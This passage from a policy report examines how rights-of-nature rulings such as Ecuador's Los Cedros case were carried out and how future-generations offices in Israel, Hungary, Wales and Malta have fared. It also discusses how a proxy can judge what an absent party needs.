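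The forest had no appointed guardian to object. The mayor's office of Cotacachi, the local municipality, sued in November 2018 under the rule that anyone may act for nature. It lost within a month, then won on appeal in June 2019, when a provincial court held that the government had failed to consult residents properly. That court did not consider the forest's rights. ENAMI took the case to the Constitutional Court, which ruled against it in November 2021.

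This time the judges relied on the rights of the forest and its species as well as on human rights to water, a healthy environment and consultation. The companies argued that exploration would do only minor damage. The court replied that, with so many rare species at stake, the state had to act before harm was certain. According to the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor, a database of such cases, the state and the developers had to show that their activities would not cause harm. The court annulled the permits and banned all mining in the forest.

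Researchers at New York University's law school then checked whether each order had been carried out. For the NYU MOTH Project's *The Impact of the Rights of Nature* (2024), they visited the forest in October 2022 and May 2024, interviewed people involved in the case and reviewed official records. They found that the companies had stopped work and left, and that no mining infrastructure remained. Verfassungsblog's *Are Rights of Nature Working?* (2024), a summary by two members of the team, dates the halt to the month after the ruling.

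Staff at a scientific station in the forest, who use camera traps and rangers to watch for intruders, had seen no sign of the companies since the judgment. The Ombudsman's Office, the public body that the court told to monitor compliance, had seen none either. By 2023 the trails and temporary camps had largely grown over.

The researchers scored compliance with each order from 1 to 5. A 5 meant full compliance, a 2 meant the responsible body had not complied, and a 1 meant it was acting against the order.

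| What the court required | Who had to do it | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop all activity and remove any infrastructure | ENAMI and its partner | 5 |
| Monitor the writing of a management plan | Ombudsman's Office | 5 |
| Do nothing in the forest that violates its rights | Everyone | 4 |
| Cover six set topics in the plan | Environment ministry | 4 |
| Include local communities, governments and scientists in the plan | Environment ministry | 3 |
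| Train the officials who issue permits | Environment ministry | 3 |
| Visit the forest every quarter for a year | Ombudsman's Office | 3 |
| Take all measures needed to preserve the forest | Environment ministry | 2 |
| Rewrite the rules on permits within a year | Environment ministry | 2 |
| Guarantee the rights of nature in all relevant decisions | All public authorities | 2 |

People complied best where they only had to stay out of the forest. The environment ministry published a management plan but had carried out none of the plan's measures by mid-2024. It held a one-day course for permit officials but did not change the rules they apply.

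Persistent pressure sometimes moved the ministry. In January 2022 the Ombudsman's Office asked the ministry what it was doing about the management plan and received no answer. The office wrote again in March, notifying the ministry's highest authority, and got a reply four days later. The office also fell short, making three visits in nearly two years instead of four in one year, and it never entered the forest on the first visit. Even so, it had a defined task and reported to a court whose orders were binding, while the directives behind the Bangladeshi commission were no longer binding.

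Community oversight worked less well here than on the Atrato. Ten communities joined a committee to monitor the ministry, but they disagreed about mining, and some of their residents had worked for the two companies. The committee's term ended before it produced any reports. The scientific station now does most of the daily protection with twelve people, which it says is far too few.

The NYU team's project promotes the rights of nature as well as studying them, so the team is not neutral. But its main finding is easy to check, and both the station's cameras and a public body's visits support it. The team also claims that without the ruling, Los Cedros would in all likelihood have suffered the deterioration and mass extinctions seen at other mining sites. That is much less certain, because the companies were still exploring, and exploration does not always lead to a mine.

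The case does help answer the sceptics' question of whether ordinary rights would have been enough. The municipality had already won on the right to consultation in 2019, yet the companies were still active when the Constitutional Court ruled in 2021. A government that loses over consultation can usually consult people and issue the permit again. The Constitutional Court prevented this by prohibiting mining in the forest altogether. A court could have reached the same result through the human right to water, so the forest's own rights may not have been essential, but they gave the judges a direct reason for a permanent ban.

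Pressure for mining elsewhere in Ecuador continues. Ecuadorinmediato's *CEDENMA cuestiona reapertura del catastro minero y advierte impactos ambientales* (2026) reports that environmental groups rejected the reopening of the national mining register, a policy they link to targets agreed with the International Monetary Fund. Silva's *Ecuador to Tender Giant Copper Mine in 2027* (2026) reports that ENAMI plans to offer another copper project, Llurimagua, in an international tender in 2027. Neither measure would lift the ban inside Los Cedros. The NYU researchers were more worried about mines next to the forest, because mine roads make it easier for illegal loggers, hunters and gold miners to enter.

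### Why one order worked and the other did not

The difference between the two places has little to do with their guardians and more to do with whom each court was trying to stop. The Atrato has the most carefully designed community guardianship of the five, and Los Cedros had none.

At Los Cedros, mining depended on a permit. The court could name the two companies that benefited from it, one of them state-owned, and cancel the permit in the judgment itself. Both companies would need permits for other projects, so openly defying the court would have put a lot at risk for them. The miners on the Atrato were operating illegally, without a permit that a court could cancel. Stopping them meant finding them across a large river basin, in a region with armed groups, and keeping them from coming back.

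The orders also required different things. ENAMI could comply by leaving, which was easy to verify. On the Atrato, the court ordered the government to devise a plan against illegal mining, and a ministry can spend years on a plan while the mining continues. The defence ministry, which is responsible for that order, has relied mainly on force. Community guardians say it has hardly discussed alternatives with them or made room for small-scale traditional mining, which many local people consider part of their culture. That makes it harder to win the cooperation of residents who know where the large machines are working.

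Timing also helped at Los Cedros. The companies had cut trails, set up temporary camps and taken soil and rock samples, but had built very little, so the forest could recover largely by itself. On the Atrato, mining was already a source of income and severe pollution when the court ruled, so even a complete halt would have left poisoned sediment and people without work.

This comparison involves only two places, which differ in many ways, so it cannot show how much each factor mattered. The record within Los Cedros supports the same explanation, though. The same judges issued all the orders in one judgment, and the companies obeyed the simple order to stop while the ministry neglected the open-ended order to protect. This also suggests that a guardian would be most useful after a court has cancelled the permits, when someone has to keep asking about the management plan every few months for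 years.

### What larger comparisons add

In 2024, Viktoria Kahui, an economist at the University of Otago in New Zealand, and two colleagues in Norway compared 14 cases. They recorded who had campaigned for nature in each place, what was damaging it, who could act as guardian, who was liable and who paid. The method was meant to produce hypotheses, not test them, according to a presentation of the work from the University of Otago (2024). Most of the cases grew out of long local resistance to farming, industry or urban development, but their legal designs had little in common.

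In the University of Otago's *Nature in its own right*, Kahui identifies liability as a key feature. The Ganges ruling and Toledo's law for Lake Erie both left it unclear who would have to pay for what, whereas New Zealand had settled such questions in the Whanganui Act. Settling liability plausibly helps an arrangement survive its first challenge, since few sensible people would agree to be a guardian if one flood could ruin them. But a river's rights can survive while its condition gets worse, as has happened on the Atrato over ten years.

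Gurman and Kieser re-examined 12 of the same cases to ask why anyone should accept the guardians' authority. Most guardians based their authority on some mixture of knowledge about the place, care for it and political appointment. Gurman and Kieser concluded that legal recognition seems more likely to lead to effective protection where several parties share the guardianship and each has clear responsibilities. They based this on their interpretation of legal texts and earlier studies, and did not compare environmental results. On the Atrato, several parties share the work but their responsibilities are far from clear, and the failures there fit this conclusion reasonably well.

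A larger review, *The making of rights of nature* (Soliev, Pirscher and Schreiber, 2025), examined how and why each place adopted such rights. It analysed 78 articles, selected from 179 published between 2012 and 2022, and did not assess whether nature was better off afterwards. Demands for justice, disputes over property and the personal involvement of powerful people mattered more than concern for the environment, which was not a common driver. Indigenous communities were not always the ones campaigning.

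That finding affects what should count as success. The Whanganui Act settled a long dispute between Māori and the Crown, so it could achieve much of its purpose even if the water did not change. Someone interested mainly in protecting the absent party would still look for cleaner water or surviving species, but few researchers have done so. More than half of the articles that Soliev and colleagues reviewed appeared in law and political science journals.

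### Is nature any better off?

May and colleagues judged in 2024 that it was too early to say how effective most guardians were. This is especially true of the Mar Menor, whose law dates only from 2022. The Whanganui's guardians, who gained no new rights to water, would have to improve the river mainly by influencing later decisions. Any effect on the water would probably be slow, and hard to separate from the effects of other policies.

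The basic obstacle to judging the ecological effects is a lack of measurements from before the legal change. The University of Otago presentation says that nobody has defined or measured the ecological outcomes of such cases in general. IFLScience's *Mother Nature Has Legal Rights in Ecuador* notes that few places collected ecological data both before and after nature gained its rights. Even the Los Cedros study scored compliance with a court's orders and did not count monkeys or bears.

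Measurements from one river would not be enough anyway, because researchers also need to know what would have happened without a guardian. The usual method is to find a similar river that has none and compare the changes in both:

effect of the guardian = change in the guarded river − change in the similar river

The estimated increase in land affected by mining on the Atrato is 50,000 hectares. If the increase had been 80,000 hectares in a similar basin with no ruling, the formula would give −30,000, and the judgment would look like a partial success. If it had been only 20,000, the formula would give +30,000, and the Atrato would have done worse than the other basin. None of the studies described here includes such a comparison.

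Finding one would be difficult because campaigners usually go to court for a river that is already in serious trouble. If mining or pollution is growing quickly, the river will probably keep getting worse for some time whatever the judges do, and its guardian will look useless. A lagoon that gains rights just after an unusually bad summer may well have a better one the next year by chance, which would make its guardian seem effective. Researchers also tend to study famous cases. The NYU team chose the Los Cedros ruling as one of the most prominent of its kind, and results there may be better than in places that attract fewer scientists, celebrities and lawyers. By December 2025 about 40 rivers and other freshwater ecosystems had legal rights, according to Rodríguez-Blásquez and colleagues, who examined Bangladesh and the Atrato in detail.

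Some of the missing data could come from the guardians. The Mar Menor's Scientific Committee is already responsible for choosing indicators for the lagoon, and if it tracks the same ones every year, later researchers will be able to compare the lagoon's condition over time. In Ecuador, scientists quoted in the University of Sussex's *Huge areas of Ecuadorian land should be protected from mining* say that many areas lack basic biological information. A non-profit company founded by one of them trains local people to record the species around them, so that a community has evidence to bring to court before a mining company arrives.

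## Offices that speak for unborn generations: their powers, record and survival

A guardian's effect is even harder to measure for unborn generations than for rivers, because researchers can neither sample water nor ask the people it represents. They have mostly compared these offices' powers, output and lifespan. Their findings help explain why strong offices are rare and give some clues about which powers governments will tolerate.

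### Twenty-five offices in seventeen countries

Rose found the 25 proxies mentioned earlier by searching the 84 countries and territories that Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, classed as free in 2022. They were in 17 countries, and 16 of the proxies still existed, in 11 countries. Most are European. As far as Rose could tell, the United States, Australia, Italy, Spain and Poland have never had one at national level. The search covered only documents in English, French and German, so it may have missed some.

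The first four proxies date from 1993, the year after the United Nations summit on sustainable development in Rio de Janeiro. Since 2004, between 15 and 18 have existed at any one time. Rose sorted all 25 proxies by who sits on them.

| Type | Members | Example | Created | Still existing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent guardian | Experts, who usually may not hold political office | Future Generations Commissioner for Wales | 9 | 4 |
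| Internal advisory or coordinating body | Members of parliament or officials, alongside their other duties | Finland's Committee for the Future | 6 | 4 |
| Stakeholder council | People from business, unions, environmental groups and elsewhere | Belgium's Federal Council for Sustainable Development | 10 | 8 |

Stakeholder councils have survived best, and Rose suggests that their ties to many parts of society may keep them stable. But those ties also mean that the councils represent present-day interests. Employers and unions hold half of the 24 votes on the Belgian council, and youth organisations hold two.

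Almost every proxy can advise, publish recommendations and talk to the public, but few can do much when a government ignores them. Rose defines "hard power" as anything that forces decision-makers to visibly address what a proxy has said, and found it in only four of the 25. Rose describes such powers in the former Israeli and Hungarian offices, the Welsh commissioner and the Belgian council. The proxies' legal foundations are often weak too. Only ten rest on an act of parliament or a constitution, and the rest have a lower-ranking rule or no legal basis.

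### From asking for papers to stopping a project

A proxy first has to find out what the government is planning. Israel's commissioner could demand documents from any body that the state auditor inspected, including ministries and state-owned companies, except papers on foreign relations that bore on national security. Hungary's ombudsman could also demand confidential information from businesses, and could enter a site when irreversible environmental damage seemed imminent. Israel's commissioner passed what he obtained to journalists, academics and campaigners to put pressure on politicians, as Rose and Hoffmann explain in *Democratic Governance for the Future* (2026), a set of case studies from the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation.

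A duty to respond addresses a problem seen at Los Cedros, where the environment ministry did not answer the Ombudsman's first letter. In Wales, the commissioner can send a public body a recommendation on how to take better account of the long term. The body must follow it unless it is satisfied that there is a good reason not to, or it chooses another course of action. It must also publish a reply, with reasons for any refusal. Hungary's ombudsman could expect an answer within 30 days. Belgium's government must explain why it rejects its council's advice, but Luxembourg's government, which has a similar council, does not have to. A minister under such a duty can still refuse and give a weak reason, but journalists and opposition politicians can criticize it if the reply is public.

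A suspensive veto lets a proxy delay a decision but not block it permanently. In Israel, this power came from a procedural rule. The Knesset, Israel's parliament, sent the commissioner every bill that the law did not class as confidential, and he told the Speaker which ones he thought would clearly affect future generations. The chair of the committee handling such a bill then had to invite him to present a written evaluation. Because he could decide how long he needed to collect data and write it, he could in effect delay the bill.

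How much leverage a commissioner gains from delaying a bill depends on the bill's deadline. Suppose a budget bill loses a tenth of its original value to the government for every week it is late, and the commissioner needs four weeks. The government would lose 40% of the bill's value by waiting, so it should prefer any amendment that loses it less than that. If the bill has no deadline, the government loses almost nothing by waiting, and the commissioner gains almost nothing by threatening a delay. The delay helps the commissioner by putting the government in a hurry, which weakens its position in Rubinstein's model of bargaining.

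An office with a right to sue can go to court without having to show that anyone has been injured yet. Hungary's ombudsman could first tell a polluter to stop and call on the responsible authority to act. If the authority's measures did not satisfy him, he could then ask a court to ban the activity and make the polluter restore the site. He could also suspend a harmful measure taken by the administration itself until a review had settled whether it was lawful. According to *The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights Ombudsman* (Krajnyák, 2023), he did not often take polluters to court, partly because this looked like doing the environmental authorities' job for them.

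### Israel: four staff and a power to delay

Israel's Commissioner for Future Generations began as the idea of one Knesset member, from a small liberal party, who won broad support for it in 2001. The Knesset appointed Shlomo Shoham, a former judge and political adviser, for five years. His remit covered a dozen policy areas, from education to the economy, but excluded foreign and security policy. He had up to four staff and about €400,000 a year.

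By Rose and Hoffmann's count, this small office worked on 273 issues, wrote 145 position papers and launched 166 legislative initiatives, some of them amendments to existing laws. Of these initiatives, 93 (56%) succeeded. Shoham's successes included a law on air pollution, legislation that grew out of a campaign against childhood obesity, and several measures to stop developers from covering open land with concrete and asphalt.

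These numbers are impressive for five people, but a count of successful initiatives does not show how many would have passed without the commissioner or how much each one mattered. Much of the published account also comes from books and chapters that Shoham wrote or co-wrote.

Shoham rarely used the power to delay, because the Knesset could amend the law that established his office by a simple majority and he did not want to antagonise its members. He did threaten delays, however. When he wanted a law to bring disabled children into ordinary schools, he informally warned government representatives that he might use the power, and the law passed quickly. Krajnyák writes that the power gave him a strong bargaining position, which he did not hesitate to maintain. This is compatible with his restraint, since a successful threat causes less resentment than a delayed budget.

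Despite this restraint, the Knesset left the post vacant when Shoham's term ended in 2006, contrary to its own law. Krajnyák dates the office's formal abolition to 2007, and Rose and Hoffmann date it to 2010. Politicians complained about the cost and about how far an unelected expert could interfere in their work. The complaint about cost seems less convincing, given how little the office spent.

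### Hungary: a strong ombudsman becomes a deputy

In Hungary, campaigners worked for well over a decade to get an ombudsman. The civic organisation Védegylet began promoting the idea in the early 1990s with a draft law by László Sólyom, the first president of the Constitutional Court. Two attempts in parliament failed. After supporters agreed to narrow the mandate from justice between generations to the environment, a third passed almost unanimously in late 2007, when Sólyom was president of the country.

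Parliament elected the lawyer Sándor Fülöp in May 2008. The law protected him better than Israeli law had protected Shoham. He had a six-year term, longer than a parliament's, and only a two-thirds majority could remove him. His office had its own line in the state budget, worth just under €1 million a year, and about 35 staff, most of them lawyers.

In its first 18 months the office handled 422 complaints, opened 271 investigations and took part in 81 consultations on draft laws. Rose and Hoffmann credit Fülöp with preventing a change to a Budapest district's development plan that would have increased pollution, and with getting a factory to comply with noise limits. He also helped secure state funding for agricultural gene collections. These are mostly local or technical results that an environmental regulator might achieve. Ministries sometimes sent him draft laws too late for a proper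 review, so even his legal right to see bills depended on officials' cooperation.

In 2010 Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party and its allies won two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to replace the constitution, which they did the following year. From January 2012, the new constitution made the ombudsman one of two deputies to a single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights. Fülöp had objected that environmental problems cut across too many fields for an office inside a hierarchy to analyse them properly. He also asked the Constitutional Court to review the abolition of the old system, but the Commissioner inherited the case along with the office and chose not to continue it, so the court rejected it. Fülöp resigned in September 2012. By then he was also in conflict with a wealthy supporter of the government.

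The deputy can still monitor policy, propose laws and join the commissioner's inquiries. He has to persuade the commissioner to open an investigation or go to the Constitutional Court, because he can't do either himself. The office has also lost the power to take polluters to court.

Even so, the deputy has had some influence. In 2017 the Constitutional Court drew on a brief from the commissioner and the deputy when it ruled against selling protected natural areas without legal guarantees for their preservation. A year later it struck down a law that would have let people drill wells and use groundwater without limit. The president of Hungary had brought that case and cited the deputy's arguments. The Hungarian Academy of Sciences and many other organisations also supported the challenge, so nobody can say how much the deputy added.

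The deputy, Gyula Bándi, was still active in 2025. In *A jövő nemzedékek szószólójának közleménye*, the Hungarian Ombudsman for Future Generations' statement on a ruling that struck down part of Hungary's climate law, he stressed the court's view that the constitutional duty to preserve natural resources also covers the climate. Rose and Hoffmann still listed the office in August 2026, using sources last checked in December 2025.

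Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Orbán in April 2026, and in June Magyar announced that Hungary would have a new constitution, according to Junge Welt's *Ungarns Premier kündigt neue Verfassung an* (2026). OSW (2026), a Polish research centre, reports that the new government has a two-thirds majority and has begun to overhaul the institutions through which Fidesz kept its influence. The deputy's post is based on an article of Orbán's constitution, so a new constitution could make the office independent again, leave it as it is or omit it.

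### Wales: plenty of advice, uneven results

Wales created its commissioner partly because the British government had closed another proxy, the UK's Sustainable Development Commission, which also covered Wales. When that commission lost its government funding, the Welsh government appointed a temporary commissioner and began work on its own law. After a long public consultation, the Welsh assembly passed the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act in 2015. Sophie Howe took office in February 2016 for a single seven-year term, and Derek Walker succeeded her in 2023.

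The Act works mainly through public administration. Most public bodies, including government departments, must set objectives that contribute to seven national goals, such as a healthier and a more equal Wales, and take all reasonable steps to meet them. They are supposed to consider the long term, prevent problems, involve the public and work with one another. The commissioner advises and monitors them. A separate official, the Auditor General, assesses how well they apply the Act (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, 2025), so the commissioner does not have to be both their adviser and their examiner.

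The office has 27 staff and a budget of about £1.6 million, plus some project funding. In the year to March 2025 it gave advice or support 540 times, ran 39 training sessions and events for 2,400 people, and analysed 2,155 steps that 33 public bodies had planned. The commissioner reported that every participant in the training had learned something, but this is little evidence of what they did afterwards.

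Rose and Hoffmann report that the commissioner's advice led directly to the government strengthening its planning requirements for health services, with more emphasis on prevention. The duty to respond also produces a record that outsiders can check. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *A year of impact powering change* reports that 37 public bodies had adopted or accepted a recommendation to work more closely with communities on local energy schemes. "Accepted" may mean only that a body has promised to act, so it will be useful to compare these replies with what gets built.

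Audit Wales' *No time to lose* (2025), which draws on five years of audits, is the best independent assessment of how the Act is working. It found that the Act has changed conversations, long-term planning and some everyday decisions. But auditors also found bodies that had given the Act little or no explicit thought, and concluded that the Act was "not driving the system-wide change that was intended."

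Neath Port Talbot Council asked residents what its objectives under the Act should be, received 1,694 survey responses and consulted the public again on a draft, but some health bodies had objectives that seemed unconnected to their main plans. When auditors visited four new regional committees in 2022, some of the people they met seemed unaware that the Act applied to them, and only two of the four committees published objectives by the legal deadline. Public bodies had made the least progress in applying the Act to financial, workforce and property planning, where an organisation's long-term intentions turn into spending.

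Some of the causes lie outside the commissioner's control. Public bodies that do not know next year's budget find it hard to invest in preventing problems 20 years away. The combined annual deficit of Welsh health bodies that overspent rose from £55 million to £183 million in about a decade. The commissioner found that local boards meant to bring public services together often lacked resources and support (BBC News, *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner*). In 2020 the Auditor General asked for a review of the Act, and had to ask again five years later.

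Audit Wales examined how public bodies apply the Act, not whether it has improved people's lives. Judging that would take the same kind of comparison as for a guarded river. For instance, the number of Welsh children in care rose by 28% between 2015 and 2024, which suggests prevention is not working well, but the number might have risen further without the Act.

### Malta: a guardian without a budget

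Malta called for national and international guardians of future generations in 1992, during the negotiations for the Rio summit. It created its own in 2012, after the government held back a draft law for about five years and then passed it shortly before an election. The Guardian of Future Generations is a commission of five people from different parts of society. Its first chair was Michael Zammit Cutajar, who had headed the United Nations' climate change secretariat.

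The commission's tasks include sustainability audits of whole sectors of the economy, proposing goals to government agencies, and building a network of researchers. In April 2015 all the members resigned because they could not do this work with the resources they had. The government did not fill the commission again until December 2016. Rose found that the resignations led to more money and staff, but the annual budget is still only €70,000, less than a fifth of what Israel's commissioner had two decades earlier.

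Malta's law requires a response to recommendations from the authority responsible for sustainable development, currently a ministry, but not to recommendations from the Guardian. The ministry's annual reports often leave out the Guardian's work. According to one report, the Guardian met eight times in 2017 and discussed various measures. Rose and Hoffmann doubt that it can be more than a symbol without more money, professional staff and a stronger mandate.

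### Scoring eight guardians

Rose (2024), in *Can we represent future generations in myopic democracies*, compared eight independent guardians, leaving out Wales's temporary commissioner. Each could score up to 21 points for its formal capacity to influence decisions:

- one point for each of nine instruments, from public outreach to the right to sue, and one more for having any hard power
- one for each of the five stages of policymaking that it can reach, from setting the agenda to evaluating results
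- one for each branch of government that it can reach: parliament, the executive and the courts
- up to three for its legal basis, with three for a place in the constitution

| Guardian | Years | Score | Legal basis | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hungarian ombudsman | 2008–2011 | 19 | Constitution | Became a deputy |
| Israeli commissioner | 2001–2006 | 15 | Act of parliament | Post left vacant, then abolished |
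| Hungarian deputy commissioner | Since 2012 | 13 | Constitution | Survives |
| Welsh commissioner | Since 2016 | 12 | Act of parliament | Survives |
| Canadian commissioner | Since 1995 | Between 6 and 12 | Act of parliament | Survives |
| Maltese guardian | Since 2012 | Between 6 and 12 | Act of parliament | Survives |
| UK Sustainable Development Commission | 2000–2011 | Same as Malta | Lesser rule | Abolished |
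| French council | 1993–1995 | 6 | Lesser rule | Post left vacant |

The score is a rough guide, as Rose acknowledges. It counts a right to hold press conferences the same as a right to sue, apart from the extra point for hard power. It also leaves out money and staff, which were the problem in Malta. The Hungarian deputy scores above the Welsh commissioner, though the commissioner is probably better placed to influence a government. The deputy has no hard power and needs a superior's agreement to use some of his main powers.

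An office can have more or less influence than its formal powers suggest. Shoham had a power to delay that he hardly dared to use. The Hungarian deputy has lost the right to sue, yet the Constitutional Court has adopted arguments from his office in important cases. The score is most useful for showing how much formal power politicians were willing to grant.

### Can short-sighted politicians create a strong guardian?

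The Münchhausen objection holds that people who neglect the future will not appoint good representatives for it. The political philosopher Michael Kates similarly argues that if politicians think only as far as the next election, they will not create an office powerful enough to stop them, and any proxy they do create will be weak.

Rose tested this by looking at the conditions in which three strong guardians began, counting a guardian as strong if it had an act of parliament behind it and at least one hard power. Five conditions ought to make far-sighted reform easier: a government of few parties, institutions too new to have become rigid, good economic growth, low unemployment, and a public that cares about more than material security. Wales met four of these, Hungary one and Israel none, yet Hungary and Israel created the two strongest guardians on record.

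This is good evidence that a strong guardian is possible even when politics is short-sighted. This may be partly because politicians can recognise their own failings. According to a Knesset document from the time, members tend to look for solutions to "current problems of concern to their voters" and hope that the rest will work out. Politicians who expect to be tempted in this way may agree to limits on themselves in advance, especially if those limits look minor.

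The politicians may also have misjudged what they were creating. The Israeli office's power to delay bills came from a rule about how long an expert could take to write an evaluation, and its full force may have been clear only once someone held the job. If so, the less encouraging lesson is that short-sighted politicians can create a strong guardian by accident.

Rose also points out that failed attempts leave few traces. Hungary's campaigners lost twice before they won, and had to give up most of the mandate they wanted. Campaigns elsewhere may have failed entirely. With only three strong guardians among all the free countries, Kates seems to be right that politics makes them rare.

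### Are strong guardians bound to be abolished?

Several scholars have drawn a different lesson from Israel and Hungary. They think a guardian that uses real power will eventually come into conflict with elected politicians, who will see it as illegitimate and get rid of it. Rose finds this more plausible than Kates's objection, since two of the three strong guardians are gone. But governments also dismantled the French council and the UK commission, which had no power to threaten anyone.

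Eight cases are too few to show whether a guardian's strength affects its survival. Governments dismantled four of the eight. If they had picked four at random, they would have included at least two of the three strong guardians half the time, and both of the two highest scorers about one time in five. The losses in Israel and Hungary are therefore compatible with strength having no effect on survival.

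The Hungarian case is also less clear than it looks, because Orbán's reform did not single out the ombudsman for future generations. It merged the ombudsmen for civil rights and for national minorities into the same new office. Defenders of the merger argued that too many separate ombudsmen would interpret the law in conflicting ways. A government that wanted weaker checks on its power overall would probably have treated a milder ombudsman much the same way. The Hungarian deputy, one of the four survivors in Rose's comparison, also survived as a result of this reform.

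Israel is the better evidence, because members of the Knesset objected to the commissioner's influence over their work. Even there, the post fell vacant when his term ended, after a change of government. All four offices were lost close to a change of government, which suggests that a guardian is most at risk when the people who created it leave power.

There is somewhat better evidence that weak offices are more likely to disappear. Nine of the 25 proxies in Rose's wider survey had disappeared, including all four of the lowest-scoring, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. Rose had not predicted this pattern before seeing the data, and one of the four seems to be Wales's temporary commissioner, which nobody meant to last. Still, it makes sense that a body with almost nothing to do would have few defenders when a government wants to save money. The president of the French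 council resigned when the government went ahead with nuclear weapons tests, and nobody filled the post again.

Rose concludes that guardians survive best when they have moderate power and when they and politicians depend on each other to some degree. Canada's commissioner, for example, works inside the Auditor General's office, and Welsh politicians approve their commissioner's budget every year. This dependence reassures a government that it can restrain the guardian, but it also creates a risk of capture, because a commissioner whose next budget needs a minister's approval has a reason to go easy on that minister.

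The type of power may matter more than the total. Among the four proxies with hard power, the two whose hard power is a duty to respond, in Wales and Belgium, have survived, while the two that could also delay bills, suspend official measures or sue have not. Four cases prove very little, but the pattern makes sense. A duty to respond leaves the final decision with elected politicians, who can refuse any recommendation if they explain why. A delay or a lawsuit can take a decision away from them when it matters most to them.

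Survival is also only part of what an absent party needs. A simple way to compare two offices is:

total effect = effect per year × years in existence

By the end of 2023, the surviving guardians had lasted 15 years on average and the dismantled ones 5.5, so a short-lived office would have to achieve nearly three times as much each year to do as much good. Israel's commissioner may have managed that, with 93 successful initiatives in five years, and laws such as the one on air pollution outlasted his term. For decisions that are hard to reverse, such as building on a coastline, a few years of strong protection may do more good than decades of advice. But once an office has closed, it cannot object if a later parliament moves to repeal the laws it helped pass.

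### What might help an office survive

The obvious way to protect these offices is to make them hard to abolish, and some scholars want voters to write guardians into constitutions by referendum. Some entrenchment does seem to help, since the two guardians in Rose's comparison that had no act of parliament behind them no longer exist. A constitution adds less protection than one might expect, because a party with enough votes can rewrite it, as Fidesz did. But it does protect an office against ordinary majorities, which would have helped in Israel, where a simple majority was enough to abolish the office.

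Leaving the post vacant was enough to silence the guardians in Israel and France, and neither country had to repeal anything. A law could prevent this by keeping the outgoing commissioner in office until a successor arrives, or by letting a court or an independent committee make the appointment if parliament misses a deadline. The office's funding needs similar protection. Hungary gave its ombudsman a separate line in the state budget, whereas the Knesset controlled its commissioner's funds and the Maltese government could withhold money from its guardian without changing the law.

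The political scientist Graham Smith proposes giving citizens' panels a role in these offices' work. Panel members are usually chosen by lot, like a jury, and hear evidence before making recommendations. A commissioner who brings a panel's view to parliament is harder to dismiss as one unelected expert with opinions. The record so far gives only limited support for this. Public support for Israel's commissioner grew after the office opened, and a strong civic campaign had created Hungary's ombudsman, but public backing saved neither office. A panel might protect an office better than general goodwill does if its members had a formal say over any change to the office, though none of the eight guardians provides a test of this.

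An office most needs support from several parties after a change of government, but broad support at its creation does not guarantee support later. The Knesset backed its commissioner broadly and the Hungarian parliament was almost unanimous, yet both offices lost their powers within about five years. When members vote to create a guardian, they have not yet seen it delay one of their bills. Labour led the Welsh government throughout its commissioner's first ten years, so that office had not faced a change of governing party. To outlast a government, a commissioner probably has to win over the opposition before it takes power by helping its members with questions they already care about, as Shoham did when he agreed to speak for living children as well as unborn ones.

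## How a proxy works out what an absent party needs

Even a well-funded commissioner with a secure post has to decide what to ask for, and the party she speaks for cannot tell her when she is wrong. Setälä (2024), in *The Politics of Non‐Existence*, distinguishes two ways future generations lose out. Misrepresentation means getting their interests wrong, through ignorance, bias or a wish to exploit them. Negligence means failing to take their interests properly into account, most obviously when everyone knows those interests and ignores them anyway.

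The distinction between misrepresentation and negligence also applies to rivers. Colombian courts that used one stock phrase for every ecosystem had not worked out what each ecosystem needed. Bangladesh's river commission already had the encroachers' names and withheld them, so a better survey would not have helped. Better forecasts, wider consultation and public criticism can correct misrepresentation. Negligence calls for making decision-makers care about the absent party or making that party harder to ignore, for example through a duty to respond.

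The two problems are often hard to tell apart. An official who does not care enough to ask for a flood forecast will misjudge what people need in 2080. Politicians can also accuse a proxy of misrepresentation to excuse their own negligence. Members of the Knesset questioned whether Israel's commissioner could legitimately speak for future generations, but Setälä suspects their real objection was that some of his views threatened strong present-day interests.

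### Measurable conditions

A proxy can set limits on physical conditions that the absent party depends on, which is the easiest method to check. For a river, the limits might be a minimum summer flow, enough dissolved oxygen for fish, and a maximum level of mercury. Germany's Constitutional Court did something similar for the climate when it reasoned from the amount of carbon dioxide Germany had left to emit.

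Setting limits assumes that some needs are basic enough to predict. People in 2200 will need drinkable water whatever their politics. Limits also avoid the non-identity problem. A big decision about energy or debt changes who meets whom and therefore who is born, so people born after a bad decision can't say it left them worse off, because without it they would not exist. In *Democracy and Future Generations* (Blog of the APA, 2025), the political philosopher Iñigo González-Ricoy describes one solution, giving rights to future people as a class rather than to particular individuals. A limit on mercury works this way because it protects whoever lives in the area it covers.

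Measurement cannot settle how healthy a river ought to be. For example, it cannot determine whether a guardian should try to restore the river to its condition before the mine, before the first dam or before farming. Indicators also leave things out. If a guardian monitors only the flow, a dam operator can release the required amount of water from the bottom of the reservoir, and that water may be too cold for fish to breed in.

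### Keeping options open

A proxy who cannot tell what later people will want can try to leave them as many choices as possible. As Israel's commissioner, Shlomo Shoham won limits on building over open land, which had this effect because a later government can still choose to build there.

Suppose a stretch of coast would be worth 100 to later people as a resort. Left open, it will be worth either 40 or 200 to them, with equal probability, and nobody yet knows which. If the present generation builds the resort, later people get 100. If it leaves the coast alone, they can build if open coast turns out to be worth only 40, and keep it open if it is worth 200. On average they get:

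½ × 100 + ½ × 200 = 150

A permanent ban on building would give them only 120 on average, so the freedom to decide later is worth 30. This calculation assumes that building will cost no more later than now. It also leaves out what living people lose by going without the resort, which a government would have to weigh against the gain.

The method is hard to apply because someone has to decide which options count. A drained marsh could become any of a hundred different housing estates, but draining it does not leave later people a hundred times better off. Keeping one option open may also close another. If engineers store nuclear waste where their successors can retrieve it, their successors can treat or reuse it but must also guard it. The proxy still has to guess what later people will value, though the guess can be less precise than if she were choosing for them.

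### People who already live with the harm

The community guardians of the Atrato drew on local knowledge to make biocultural calendars of harvests and customs, which gave ministries information that officials in Bogotá could not easily have gathered. This approach assumes that people who depend on a river notice what is happening to it and are harmed when its condition worsens.

A calendar of harvests mainly describes what people need from the river, which may differ from what the river needs. People along the Atrato and around Los Cedros did not all oppose mining, for instance. Knowledge built up over generations may also become less reliable once mining or a warmer climate changes when the river floods. It seems best to combine this knowledge with measurements, since fishers can tell scientists where to take samples and the samples can show whether the fishers' explanation is right.

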